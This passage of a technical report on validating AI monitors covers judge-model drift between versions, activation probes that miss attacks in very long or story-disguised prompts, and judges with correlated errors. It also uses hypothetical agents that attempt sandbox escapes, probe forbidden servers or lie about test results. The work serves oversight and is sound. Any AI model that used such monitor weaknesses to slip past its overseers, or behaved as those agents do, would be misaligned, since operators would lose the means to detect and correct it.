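Of the 243 most serious findings, which went to human investigators, 220 were artefacts of a check that compared the expected number of documents with the number processed. The test software had counted hidden macOS files, so it expected 20 documents when only ten existed. Excluding these false alarms leaves 23 serious findings. Boston and colleagues acknowledge the error in a footnote and in their results, but in their discussion they still describe the alarm as a real loss of documents between stages.

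The study cannot show how often integration defects dominate in practice. It tested one immature system on one synthetic auditing task, with defects the researchers already knew about. The system itself never reported an error, and the monitors used rules and statistics rather than judge models.

The document-count alarm was easy to recognise as a constant fault because it appeared in every run. If the hidden files had entered the count only a week before an incident, the alarm would have looked like a strong precursor, absent for months and then present every day until the incident.

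### Judge models that change between versions

A new judge version can change scores in three ways, according to Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They write a judge's score for an item x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b).

Here z(x) contains the judge's assessments of separate criteria, w gives their weights, b is an offset, and g converts the total into a score. If only b changes, every total shifts by the same amount and the items keep their order. If w changes, some items swap places. If g becomes too flat, different items receive the same score.

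Zhang and Yang asked old and new versions of three open models to score the same machine-learning research proposals, using the same instructions.

| Update | Average change | Change in the top-scoring 30% | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | Offset |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly due to chance | 39% | Order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | Lost resolution |

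Rerunning the same version also changed the top 30%, but updating it added 12, 35 and 14 percentage points to that change, respectively. If an AI monitor sends its highest-scoring sessions to reviewers, a comparable update would change which sessions they read, even if the total number stayed the same.

The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments about each one, so a person reading a few of them might not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation, and the new version could still tell good work from bad on a separate set of code reviews. A judge that passes a test on one task may therefore fail on another.

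The average shift can also be large in commercial models. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the main set of proposals. Assuming normally distributed scores, if a model judging agent sessions became stricter by the same amount, a threshold set at three standard deviations would raise about 11,600 false alarms per million harmless sessions instead of 1,350.

Correcting the average gap does not restore the old scores. For Qwen and Gemma, a straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in the changes to individual proposals' scores. Giving both versions the same background facts barely reduced the average gap, so adding context to the prompt is unlikely to solve the problem.

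*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found similar instability in essay grading. Its researchers had predicted that updates would change severity but leave a standard measure of agreement about the same. Severity changed in all five updates tested, and agreement clearly changed in four. Agreement rose between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, then fell between 4.5 and 4.6, so an operator cannot assume that a provider's updates always push scores in one direction. The study used hosted models, whose scores can change because of the provider's software as well as the model.

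Even an unchanged judge can give different scores when the input looks different. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that judges were vulnerable to paraphrasing and minor formatting changes. A new log format could therefore make suspicion scores jump on the day it is released.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

When live scores move, rescoring old material can show whether the judge is responsible. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, used a fixed set of "anchors", examples that people had already scored. The current judge regularly rescores an anchor a, and the software calculates

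gap(a) = judge's score − human score.

New behaviour by the monitored system cannot affect the anchors, so a lasting change in the average gap must come from the judge. Li tracked the gap with a betting test of the kind described in the previous section, and used a second test to check the live scores for a decline in quality. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of items after the live alarm, the software attributes the problem to the judge.

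The experiments used 200 anchors and rescored one for every five live items. Switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most scores slightly. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 simulated runs on assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on text summaries. It never attributed the change to the system in any of these runs, partly because the live test was designed to detect only falling scores, and the new judge tended to give higher ones.

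A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it made the live scores fall. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on replies and in all 120 on summaries. It was often wrong when there were too few anchors. In a simulated judge change with 50 anchors and one anchor rescored for every 20 items, it wrongly identified the system as the cause in 48 of 60 runs, because the live alarm came long before the anchor alarm.

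A serious weakness of this rule for early warning is that an operator who stops at a verdict of "judge" could dismiss a real precursor that coincides with a judge update. In half of the strict-prompt runs, the system had also got worse, but Li still counted "judge" as correct because a changed judge makes the live scores unreliable. After such a verdict, the operator should therefore rescore the live sessions with the old version of the judge or have someone read a sample of them.

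### Probes outside their training conditions

Activation probes need little extra compute because they reuse numbers the monitored model has already computed, but they can fail when the text differs from their training examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured this with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most probes on short prompts, then tested them on short and very long ones. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads.

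| Probe | Missed attacks, short → long | False alarms, short → long |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% → 99.1% | 1.1% → 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% → 87.9% | 0.3% → 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% → 1.7% | 1.0% → 13.6% |
| Attention-trained, using maximum scores | 8.4% → 0.0% | 1.9% → 44.0% |
| Trained and used with maximum scores, 20 components | 9.5% → 0.0% | 1.1% → 82.1% |
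| Attention-weighted average in short windows | 8.6% → 3.0% | 0.7% → 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long text | 9.4% → 1.3% | 0.6% → 1.2% |

How each probe combines its token scores helps explain the pattern. A 200-token attack makes up about 0.02% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes a plain average. A maximum keeps the strongest score, but a long text contains many more harmless tokens that could produce a high one.

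An operator could mistake either failure for a change in the agents' behaviour. If users began submitting whole code repositories, the 20-component probe would flag most harmless requests, and the plain average would miss nearly every attack. If an incident followed a week later, the 20-component probe would seem to have predicted it, although it had reacted only to the length of the text.

The last two designs largely fix the length problem. The first averages scores within short windows and keeps the highest average, while the second requires long training examples, which made training 22 times as expensive. Neither is reliable in every setting. The windowed probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues made the long prompts by adding code to shorter requests, so error rates on real long prompts may differ.

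A good overall score can hide weak performance at a usable threshold. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise high-stakes situations, where an AI system's response could have serious consequences. On six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations involving software tools, the average AUROC exceeded 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. But with false positives limited to 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

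Single words sometimes caused the probe to misclassify text. It classified a harmless question about taking a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed "emergency". A customer who added that word to a standard form might cause a burst of alarms. An operator can correct some of this mismatch with labelled examples from the intended setting, since as few as 32 improved performance. GPT-4o supplied most of the labels, and half of the test cases were high-stakes, a far larger share than a monitor would normally encounter.

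Updating the monitored model can also make a probe's scores misleading. The probe learned patterns in the old model's activations, and the same activation values may mean something different in the new model. The operator needs to retest the probe, and perhaps retrain it, before comparing scores from before and after the update.

### Alarms that follow human suspicion

A detector can work correctly and still only repeat what people already suspect. The clearest evidence comes from a hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. A model from the software company Epic had calculated a risk score every 20 minutes during each stay.

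Doctors often suspect sepsis before a patient meets its formal definition, and they order blood cultures or a lactate test, or start antibiotics or fluids. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The orders went into the electronic record that supplied the prediction model's data, and antibiotics were one of its inputs. The researchers therefore tested how well the model performed when they excluded predictions made after these orders.

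| Predictions included | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. Its precision was 5%, about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so doctors learned almost nothing from an alarm.

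Removing the doctors' suspicions may not explain the whole decline, because any model has less information to use earlier in a hospital stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell between the last two stages, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell by 0.15 and the comparison model by 0.09, which suggests that having less data earlier in the stay accounts for much of the drop and reliance on doctors' actions for some of the rest. The study covered only one medical centre.

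*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested the first version of the model on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The median lead time was zero minutes. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*).

The updated model appears much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90 across four sites, when researchers measured it against the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. In the cases it caught, the median alarm came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that sign, depending on the site. The 2024 findings still show how much a detector's apparent performance can depend on the validator's choice of cutoff time,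 but they do not describe Epic's current model.

An investigation that starts before an AI agent incident could have the same effect, although this example is an analogy, not a documented case. An engineer notices something odd at 09:00, turns on detailed logging and asks the agent unusual questions about its permissions. The detector raises an alarm at 10:00 because the sessions now contain more records and more talk of restricted systems. When the incident occurs at noon, the alarm appears to have given two hours' warning, but the engineer was already investigating.

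To test for this, the validator needs to find the first sign that someone suspected a problem, such as a support ticket, a staff message or a change to the logging level, and discard everything after it. The validator can then check whether the detector would have raised an alarm on the earlier data alone. The control windows need similar cut-off times. Otherwise, they will contain more data than the periods before incidents, and the detector may look worse than it is.

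### Four instrument checks

The most complete check sends known cases through the entire chain. The operator creates an artificial session at the point where agents normally produce records, then confirms that every event reaches storage once, in the right order and with the right timestamp, and that the final score is close to the expected one. Giving the same text directly to the judge would miss any fault in the collector. The cases should include short and long sessions and scores just above and below the threshold, because a test can miss faults outside the range it covers, as the built-in test signal at Corralitos did with a fault at frequencies it did not include.

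The operator should also rescore frozen samples after every update. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls, with three checks in a fixed order. First, if more than half of the items receive the same score, or the judge barely separates good cases from bad ones, the operator should not use it. Second, if the items' order changes more between the old and new versions than between two runs of either one, the operator should rescore the old records or keep the old judge. Third, if the order is stable but more than 10% of items cross the decision threshold, recalibration may be enough.

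These limits are provisional, because Zhang and Yang set them after seeing some of their data. Their specially chosen test items also made the shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 look too small (0.45 standard deviations instead of 0.73) and Gemma's look too large (0.30 instead of 0.11). An operator should therefore add a random sample of ordinary sessions to the test items. Regularly rescoring the same items also helps when the provider changes a model without notice. *LLM Judges as Raters* used a fixed set of "canary" essays for this.

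Comparing counts between systems can show where records went missing. Suppose the agent platform and the log store both report 10,412 sessions, but only 9,873 have a verdict. The 539 missing verdicts suggest a fault in the judge or its parser rather than the collector. The operator should also compare session identifiers, because 50 lost sessions and 50 duplicates would leave the totals unchanged. Both systems must count the same things, or the check will raise false alarms, as it did with the hidden macOS files.

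A change log should cover the logging software, the judge, clocks, sampling rates, parsers, probes and red-team exercises. It should also record when staff began to suspect a problem. Each entry needs an exact time and the traffic affected, since a change may reach only some users. Staff should be able to add corrections but not overwrite old entries, because knowing about an incident can affect how people remember the days before it.

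When validators find a measurement fault, they should mark the whole affected period, including the parts far from any incident. If the original telemetry is intact, they can repair the fault and recalculate the scores. Otherwise, they should exclude the whole period from the evaluation, because excluding only the false alarms would make the detector look more accurate without improving its warnings.

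## Running the detector over the whole archive

Once validators have repaired or excluded faulty records, they can measure how often the detector raises alarms when no incident follows. This requires a full-archive review, in which the unchanged detector scores every retained record, not only those from the days around an incident. Thomas and colleagues did the equivalent with 21 months of data from Corralitos. Most of the methods come from research on earthquakes, epilepsy and ecosystems, so applying them to AI logs is an analogy. The AI examples below are invented.

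### Freezing, scoring and revealing the dates

The validator first freezes the detector by storing its code, the judge model's version and instructions, the parser's default values, the threshold, the warning window and the rule for updating the baseline. Detectors in live use seldom stay the same for long. QuakeFinder, for example, alerted its staff when the number of magnetic pulses at a station passed a limit, and described those limits as "constantly being refined", in some cases daily. Because the limits kept changing, a single false-alarm rate calculated from those alerts would mean little.

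Even a frozen detector can use information from after the moment it is scoring. A rolling baseline must use only records from before that moment. A judge model trained after July 2026 may have had news reports of the attack on Hugging Face in its training data, and could give a high score to the sessions that led to the attack because they match those reports. The validator can use a judge whose training data ended before the incident, or replace the names and dates in the records.

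Before scoring anything, the validator lists which records survive and which are missing for each day and product. Operators often keep more records from around the time of an incident. Suppose a company deletes the output of its agents' tools after 30 days, but investigators saved all of it from the week before each incident. Those weeks contain far more text than most others, so a detector that reacts to the amount of text will seem to predict incidents. To make the periods comparable, the validator removes the extra text from a working copy of the archive.

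The detector then scores every period in chronological order. At a million sessions a day, 600 days would require 600 million judgements, so some operators will have to settle for scoring every incident window and a random sample of control windows. They need to draw the sample before anyone sees a score.

A script, or a person who has not seen the incident list, marks the start and end of every alarm episode and saves the result. The reviewer then compares the alarms with the change log, notes which ones began when a new judge was introduced or a collector failed, and decides which periods to exclude. No one reveals the incident dates until the reviewer has made these decisions.

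The last step is to compare incident windows with control windows. The controls should match the incident windows in length, model version and days of the week, and have similar levels of traffic. They should exclude the days after an incident, when investigators may be rerunning agents. Nobody should choose controls by looking at the signal, because picking weeks with normal retry counts would guarantee quiet controls.

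### Gaps, samples, deletions and old versions

The validator should exclude gaps in the telemetry when calculating the share of time under alarm. If 60 of 600 days are missing and alarms cover 108 of the rest, the share is 108/540, or 20%, rather than 18%. When an incident's whole warning window falls in a gap, nobody knows whether the detector would have caught it, so the validator should calculate the results twice, counting the incident once as caught and once as missed. An evaluation of the whole monitoring service should count it as missed, because an operator without telemetry would have had no warning.

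If the operator kept a random 5% of sessions, a precursor confined to one session has a 5% chance of being in the archive, while one spread over 20 sessions has a 64% chance of leaving at least one there. A quiet month in the sampled period is therefore weaker evidence that no precursor occurred than a quiet month with full logs. The validator can also draw a random 5% of sessions from the months with full logs, score them, and repeat this several times to see how much the results vary.

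The validator should not try to recover deleted private data. Where the operator removed the text but kept times, tool names and error codes, the validator can run a reduced detector on those fields throughout the archive and report its results separately. Filling the gaps with average scores would add quiet periods that nobody observed. Deletion is also rarely random. If banks forbid the storage of their sessions and hobbyists do not, the archive's false-alarm rate will be based on hobbyists' sessions and not on banks'.

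If an older judge scored part of the archive, the validator should rescore the original records with the frozen judge. If only the old scores survive, the validator should treat them as coming from a different detector. Activation probes are harder to rerun because recomputing the activations requires the old model. Rescoring doesn't correct for changes in the monitored model, so each incident window needs controls from the same model version.

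### Fifteen alarms in 600 days

Suppose that an archive covers 600 days and four incidents. The frozen detector raised 15 alarms, each of which opened a separate eight-day window, so 120 days, or 20% of the time, were under alarm. Two of the four incidents fall inside. If incidents fall independently at random, the chance of two or more hits is

1 − 0.8⁴ − 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.18.

A detector with no skill would therefore do this well in 18% of such archives. The result is much weaker evidence if the team tried other signals first. With ten independent signals, each in alarm 20% of the time, the chance that at least one catches two or more incidents is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%.

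| Incidents caught, out of four | Chance for one signal | Chance that at least one of ten does this well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 59% | over 99% |
| 2 or more | 18% | 86% |
| 3 or more | 2.7% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.6% |

Three hits would pass the usual 5% test for a signal chosen in advance, but after a search through ten signals only four hits would pass. Researchers who predict epileptic seizures make the same correction. *Focal onset seizure prediction using convolutional networks* (2018) compares its predictor with a random one, for which the chance of at least k hits among K seizures is

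1 − [Σ C(K, j) Pʲ (1 − P)ᴷ⁻ʲ]ᵈ, for j from 0 to k − 1,

where P is the chance of hitting one seizure and d is the number of independent features. Setting K = 4, k = 2, P = 0.2 and d = 10 gives the 86% in the table. Signals drawn from the same logs are seldom independent. If all ten were copies of one another the chance would still be 18%, so the true figure usually lies somewhere between the two.

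Random alarms can also overlap, which reduces the time they cover. *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction* (2020) accounts for this with P ≈ 1 − e^(−rw), where r is the alarm rate and w is the window length. Fifteen random alarms over 600 days would cover about 18% of the time, and the chance of two or more hits would fall to 15%.

Comparing incident windows with control windows leads to much the same conclusion. If the eight days before each incident count as an incident window and the 14 days after it are discarded, the remaining 512 days make up to 64 eight-day control windows. If the other 13 alarms all began in control windows, the detector raised an alarm in 2 of 4 incident windows (50%) and 13 of 64 control windows (20%). Despite this seemingly large difference, chance would produce at least two alarms in the incident windows 21% of the time, according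 to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts.

A result of 18% does not prove the detector is useless. A detector that catches half of all incidents would catch three or more out of four only 31% of the time, so it would usually fail this test. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends estimating the trade-off between missed events and false alarms for the data at hand, to avoid using warning signals where the data are too weak to support them.

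The example also shows why the reviewer should decide on exclusions before learning the incident dates. Suppose an analyst who knows the dates drops 8 of the 13 false alarms for plausible reasons, such as a busy server or a new customer, but keeps their days in the total. Alarms then cover 56 days, or 9% of the time, and the chance of two or more hits falls from 18% to 4.6%, so the detector passes the 5% test even though it caught no more incidents.

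Mixing model versions can mislead in the same direction. Suppose an old model ran for 400 days with 3 alarms and no incidents, and a new one ran for 200 days with 12 alarms and all four incidents. The totals are unchanged, but alarms covered 48% of the new model's run. A random detector with that coverage would have a 66% chance of catching at least two of the four incidents.

### Shifting the alarms in time

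The binomial calculation goes wrong when alarms or incidents cluster. In an extreme case, all 15 alarm windows run back to back through a busy 120-day period, and all four incidents fall within one week of it. Treating the incidents as independent gives a 0.16% probability of four hits by chance, although the four hits provide little more evidence than one.

A better test slides the whole alarm series along the calendar. The validator moves every alarm by the same number of days, brings any that run off the end back in at the beginning, and counts the hits again. The spacing between alarms stays the same, and so does the spacing between incidents. After trying many shifts, the validator calculates

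p = (1 + shifts with at least as many hits) / (1 + all shifts).

In the extreme case, where the first and last incidents are six days apart, 114 of the 600 possible positions cover all four incidents. The chance is therefore 19%, over a hundred times the binomial figure. The validator can instead move the incidents and leave the alarms in place. *Fluctuations in EEG band power at subject-specific timescales over minutes to days* (2020) did much the same with seizure onset times, using 500 random shifts.

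Shuffling the days individually would destroy the clusters that make the test necessary. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) explains that shuffling gives exact control of false positives when the observations are independent and come from the same distribution, but may not otherwise. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) shuffled random walks, in which each value builds on the last, to measure how badly the test fails. Time-shifting belongs to the same family of tests but preserves the dependence over time, as *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) notes.

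Software does not always make this distinction. *CoinCalc* (2016), a package for comparing two series of events, offers a quick formula that assumes the windows cover only a small part of the record. Here they cover 120 of 600 days, which is not a small part. The package also offers a shuffle test, but it places events uniformly at random, so it does not preserve clusters either. For events that come from a score crossing a threshold, *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (2015) describes another remedy, in which the analyst generates artificial scores with the same distribution and the same correlation over time as the real ones, then applies the same threshold.

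Shifting also has limits. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), a study of brain recordings, found that small shifts barely change a slowly varying signal and that short recordings allow too few independent shifts. The 120-day block of alarms has the same problem, because a 600-day archive has room for only five non-overlapping positions of the block. Even a perfect score could therefore hardly have a p-value below one in five, and trying all 600 shifts adds no real information.

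Wrapping alarms around to the beginning also joins the newest records to the oldest, which may come from very different models. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) avoids this join by testing a segment of the record and shifting one series up to N steps each way. If the two series are independent, the real alignment ranks among the top m results with a probability of at most m/(N + 1). A validator could use the incidents from the middle 400 days and shift the alarms by up to 100 days in either direction. The detector would pass the 5% test only if the real alignment ranked among the top five of 201, with ties counting against the detector.

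That guarantee requires the shifted series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. If traffic doubled over the period the archive covers, alarms and incidents may both fall mostly in the later half, and this growth could make the detector look predictive in a shift test. Testing within one model version helps, as does shifting by whole weeks if both series follow the working week. A team that has tried ten signals can shift all ten together and record the best result each time, which accounts for any overlap between the signals.

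### Studying only the systems that collapsed

People often look for precursors by collecting disasters and checking what came before them. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed how this can make chance patterns look like warnings. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the probability of the evidence if a person is innocent with the probability that the person is innocent given the evidence. In a 1968 case, an expert told a California court that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a suspect's description, but several people might match in a population of millions. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

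Boettiger and Hastings applied the idea to tipping points, where a slow change eventually makes a lake, reef or fishery collapse. In theory, such a system recovers from disturbances more and more slowly as it nears the point. Its variance and its autocorrelation (how closely each reading resembles the one before) should therefore rise. To find out whether the same signs could appear without any tipping point ahead, they simulated an animal population of size n with constant birth and death rules:

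births = Kn² / (n² + h²), deaths = en + a.

With the plotted parameter values (K = 500, h = 200, e = 0.5 and a = 180), births and deaths balance at about 504 animals. Below about 250, deaths outnumber births and the population tends to die out. The rules never changed during a run, so the population could collapse only through an unlucky series of births and deaths, not because it was approaching a tipping point.

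Each run lasted 50,000 time units, with a reading every 50. The researchers selected 266 runs that ended in collapse and cut each record off while the population was still above the threshold. They measured variance and autocorrelation in a moving window and tested each for a trend using Kendall's rank correlation, which is positive when later values tend to be higher than earlier ones. The collapsed populations showed rising variance and autocorrelation more often than a random sample of runs, although the same rules had produced both groups. A second population model showed a similar bias.

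A stable population can cross the threshold only through a quick run of losses, because births pull it back more strongly the further it falls. That run produces the warning signs by raising the variance and making neighbouring readings more alike. Every one of these populations did collapse, but Boettiger and Hastings argue that a forecaster who saw the same signs beforehand would still have expected a recovery, because most such falls reverse.

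They could not recommend cutting off the final fall, because in real data nobody knows exactly where it begins, and cutting too early could remove a true warning. A method that fitted a model of an approaching tipping point found no sign of one in any of the 266 runs, though they did not claim that it is immune to the bias. They preferred repeated experiments, which also supply the runs without a collapse.

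An AI operator could make the same mistake by collecting 20 sandbox escapes and finding that blocked attempts rose before most of them. Blocked attempts would also rise before an escape that came from a chance run of attempts. As controls, the operator needs all the sessions in which attempts rose just as much but the agent then gave up. A follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), found that any unusually large deviation can produce the misleading signs, whether or not a collapse follows. An archive therefore probably contains many harmless sessions that look like precursors.

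*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that variability in financial data rose before every known crash it examined, which would be perfect recall. But in seven other cases variability rose strongly and no crash followed, and a study of crashes alone would have missed them. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show such signals without ever making an abrupt transition.

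### A decade of QuakeFinder data

A weak positive result can also hold up across a full archive. In 2022, Heavlin and colleagues from QuakeFinder and Google published a case-control study of magnetic readings, which compared periods before earthquakes with similar periods at other times. According to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, they used data recorded between 2005 and 2019 at 125 stations along major Californian faults.

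The researchers looked for earthquakes with readings from two nearby stations, so that traffic or building work beside one station was less likely to be mistaken for a signal. ScienceAlert's *California Quakes Mysteriously Preceded by Shifts in Earth's Magnetic Field* reports that they excluded pairs without suitable recordings, which left 19 earthquakes above magnitude 4.5. QuakeFinder explains that the controls came from the same pairs of stations at other times, so differences in location and geology could not account for the result. The researchers trained their algorithms on half of the data and tested what they found on the other half.

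The test confirmed a modest signal between 72 and 24 hours before the earthquakes. QuakeFinder reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5, or 0.96 after a supplementary analysis corrected for average global magnetic activity. It says physical scientists usually want at least 1. If the ratio means the average shift divided by the standard deviation of normal readings, an alarm set to go off in 5% of normal periods would catch about 13% of the earthquakes at a ratio of 0.5 and 25% at 0.96. A signal this weak can be statistically significant without being useful as a warning. Dan Schneider, QuakeFinder's director and a co-author, told Eos that the team was not claiming the signal occurs before every earthquake.

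The design deals with several of the problems at Corralitos, but an even split of 19 earthquakes leaves only nine or ten for the test. The correction for global activity is also less persuasive if the team chose it after seeing the first result.

QuakeFinder calls this the second study to find a significant link in its Californian data. Both studies used the same archive and found different signals, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. The 2019 study used single stations and reported more magnetic activity 4 to 12 days before earthquakes above magnitude 4, whereas the later one reported a signal 1 to 3 days before larger earthquakes.

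The reported confidence varies as well. QuakeFinder's announcement of the 2019 study gives 98.6%, and a later post cites "one case" in which chance would produce the result once in 475 times. In the seminar summary *Are there geomagnetic precursors to earthquakes?*, QuakeFinder researcher Kappler states that both studies rejected the hypothesis of no precursor at the 99.7% level after crude compensation for noise. Different figures for one study suggest that several analyses were run, and readers need to know how many to interpret the best result.

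The US Geological Survey says in *Are earthquakes associated with variations in the geomagnetic field?* that decades of work have produced no convincing evidence of electromagnetic precursors. In *A Closer Cooperation between Space and Seismology Communities*, Pilipenko and Shiokawa (2024) re-analysed several other claimed magnetic effects and found that global magnetic activity could explain all of them. QuakeFinder reports that its signal became clearer after the correction for global activity, which counts somewhat in the signal's favour. The remaining doubt is whether the signal will appear in new earthquakes.

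### Persistent faults and repeated tuning

A longer archive does not correct a fault that is present throughout it. If a log collector loses successful calls whenever the servers are busy, and incidents are also more common then, 600 days of data will make the artefact look more convincing than 60 would. Matching the control windows by server load would reduce the problem, but only a validator who suspects that load matters will do this.

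Wang, Christman and colleagues (2021) found a likely case of this in an earlier QuakeFinder claim (*Assessment of a claimed ultra-low frequency electromagnetic (ULFEM) earthquake precursor*). They confirmed that a station near Alum Rock, California, had recorded more magnetic pulses before a 2007 earthquake, but the number depended on arbitrary thresholds. They saw no such increase before a smaller earthquake there in 2010. Pulses were more common at the hours when people were most active, which suggests that they came from local human activity rather than the fault.

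Tuning also makes an archive less useful for testing, because an incident that has guided an adjustment can no longer test the result. Setting aside part of the archive before tuning prevents this, but an operator with four incidents who set aside half would have only two for the test. If alarms covered 20% of the time, the detector would have to catch both incidents to pass, and there would be a 4% chance of it doing so by luck. If it failed twice and was adjusted slightly after each failure, a pass on the third attempt would be unconvincing.

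New records test a detector more fairly than the archive does. In *Statistical Analysis of Pre‐earthquake Electromagnetic Anomalies in the ULF Range* (2020), Warden, MacLean and colleagues, including QuakeFinder's Schneider, approximately reproduced a Japanese finding of magnetic anomalies 6 to 15 days before earthquakes between 2001 and 2010. The anomalies disappeared when they took the earthquake dates from a different catalogue, and the same method found nothing significant in data from 2013 to 2018. An AI operator can repeat both checks by using a second incident list and scoring the records that arrive after the detector is frozen. At a rate of four incidents in 600 days, however, it would wait about 300 days for the next two.

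## Checking a signal against independent data

A full-archive review uses the same telemetry and the same judge throughout, so it can miss a fault that affects the whole archive. To find such a fault, the validator needs comparison data, meaning records from a source that does not share the fault. The real cases below come from geophysics and atmospheric science and apply to AI monitors only by analogy. The AI examples are invented.

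### What makes a source independent

Whether a source is independent depends on which fault the validator suspects. A firewall log is independent of a faulty judge model, because no judge model reads it, but not of a wrong clock if the firewall and the detector take their time from the same server. Ideally, the second source would share no instrument, processing software or judge model with the detector. Few AI operators have such a source, so the validator should list every component the two sources share and treat a fault in any of them as still possible.

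The validator must also be able to predict clearly what the source will show, and must write that prediction down before looking at the data. Suppose a judge model flags more attempts by agents to reach forbidden servers. If attempts have increased, the firewall should show more refused connections from the same machines in the same hours, whereas its count should stay level if the judge has only become stricter. A record of total computing costs would be useless here, because neither explanation predicts how costs would change.

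Independent data helped test explanations for the magnetic pulses near Alum Rock, California. Lightning and solar disturbances affect a wide area, so two sets of nearby stations should record them at the same moments. Wang and colleagues found that most pulses in QuakeFinder's data had no match in data from stations run by Stanford and the US Geological Survey. This ruled out both natural explanations and strengthened the case for local human activity.

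### Comparison sources for AI agents

Suppose the suspicious signal is a rise in the share of a new model's sessions that a judge flags. Each source in the table should respond differently to a change in the agents than to a change in the judge.

| Comparison source | If the new model's agents have changed | If the judge has become stricter | What it may still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged older model, scored by the same judge | Level | Rises | Log collector, customers |
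| Similar deployment without the suspected behaviour, scored by the same judge | Level | Rises | Log collector, model, system prompt |
| Infrastructure logs, such as firewall and file-access records | Rise, if the behaviour leaves traces there | Level | Clock, log storage |
| Detector of another kind, such as a count of refused commands | Rises, if the behaviour causes refusals | Level | Telemetry |
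| User and employee reports | May rise, often days later | Level | Publicity about the alarms |

An older model is a good control only if its work has stayed the same. Customers with the hardest tasks may move to the new model first, which leaves the old one with easier work and fewer flags. Comparing only customers who still use both models reduces this problem.

Infrastructure logs are the closest to an independent measurement, because the operating system or firewall writes them whether or not the agent mentions what it did. But a firewall log doesn't record whether an agent lied to a user about its test results, so a lack of log entries would not be evidence that the alarm was false. Reports from users and staff cover some of these cases, and are most informative when the people reporting did not know about the alarm. They omit whatever nobody noticed, as the employee reports at OpenAI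 did.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A second judge model may not provide an independent check. Two judges built on the same model learned from the same text, so even with different instructions they may accept the same plausible excuse or mistake the same harmless command for an attack. Judges from different companies can also make the same mistakes, because their training texts overlap and they read the same log, which may have gaps.

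The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. If two judges wrongly flag shares e₁ and e₂ of harmless sessions, the share that both wrongly flag is

e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, or 1,000 per million. If their errors were independent (ρ = 0), both would wrongly flag only one session per million. With ρ = 0.3, both would wrongly flag 301. The second judge would still remove about 70% of the first one's false alarms, but an operator who assumed independence would expect it to remove nearly all of them.

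Shared errors also hide misconduct. If two judges each miss 20% of bad sessions, 4% of those sessions would get past both judges if their errors were independent, and 12% would if their errors had a correlation (ρ) of 0.5.

The overall rate of agreement is a poor guide to whether two judges make independent errors. Two judges that each flag 0.1% of sessions will agree on at least 99.8% of sessions, even if they never flag the same one. A better test is to take sessions that one judge flagged but people found harmless, and count how many the other judge also flagged. If it flagged 60 out of 200, it repeated 30% of the first judge's false alarms, compared with about 0.1% if their errors were independent. The validator should run a similar test on known misconduct to see how often both judges miss the same case. The people who label the sessions should not see either judge's verdict.

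A simpler detector may share fewer errors with a judge than another judge would. For example, a program's count of refused commands does not depend on the agent's excuses, although the count will still be wrong if the collector drops records.

### Aligning and comparing two series

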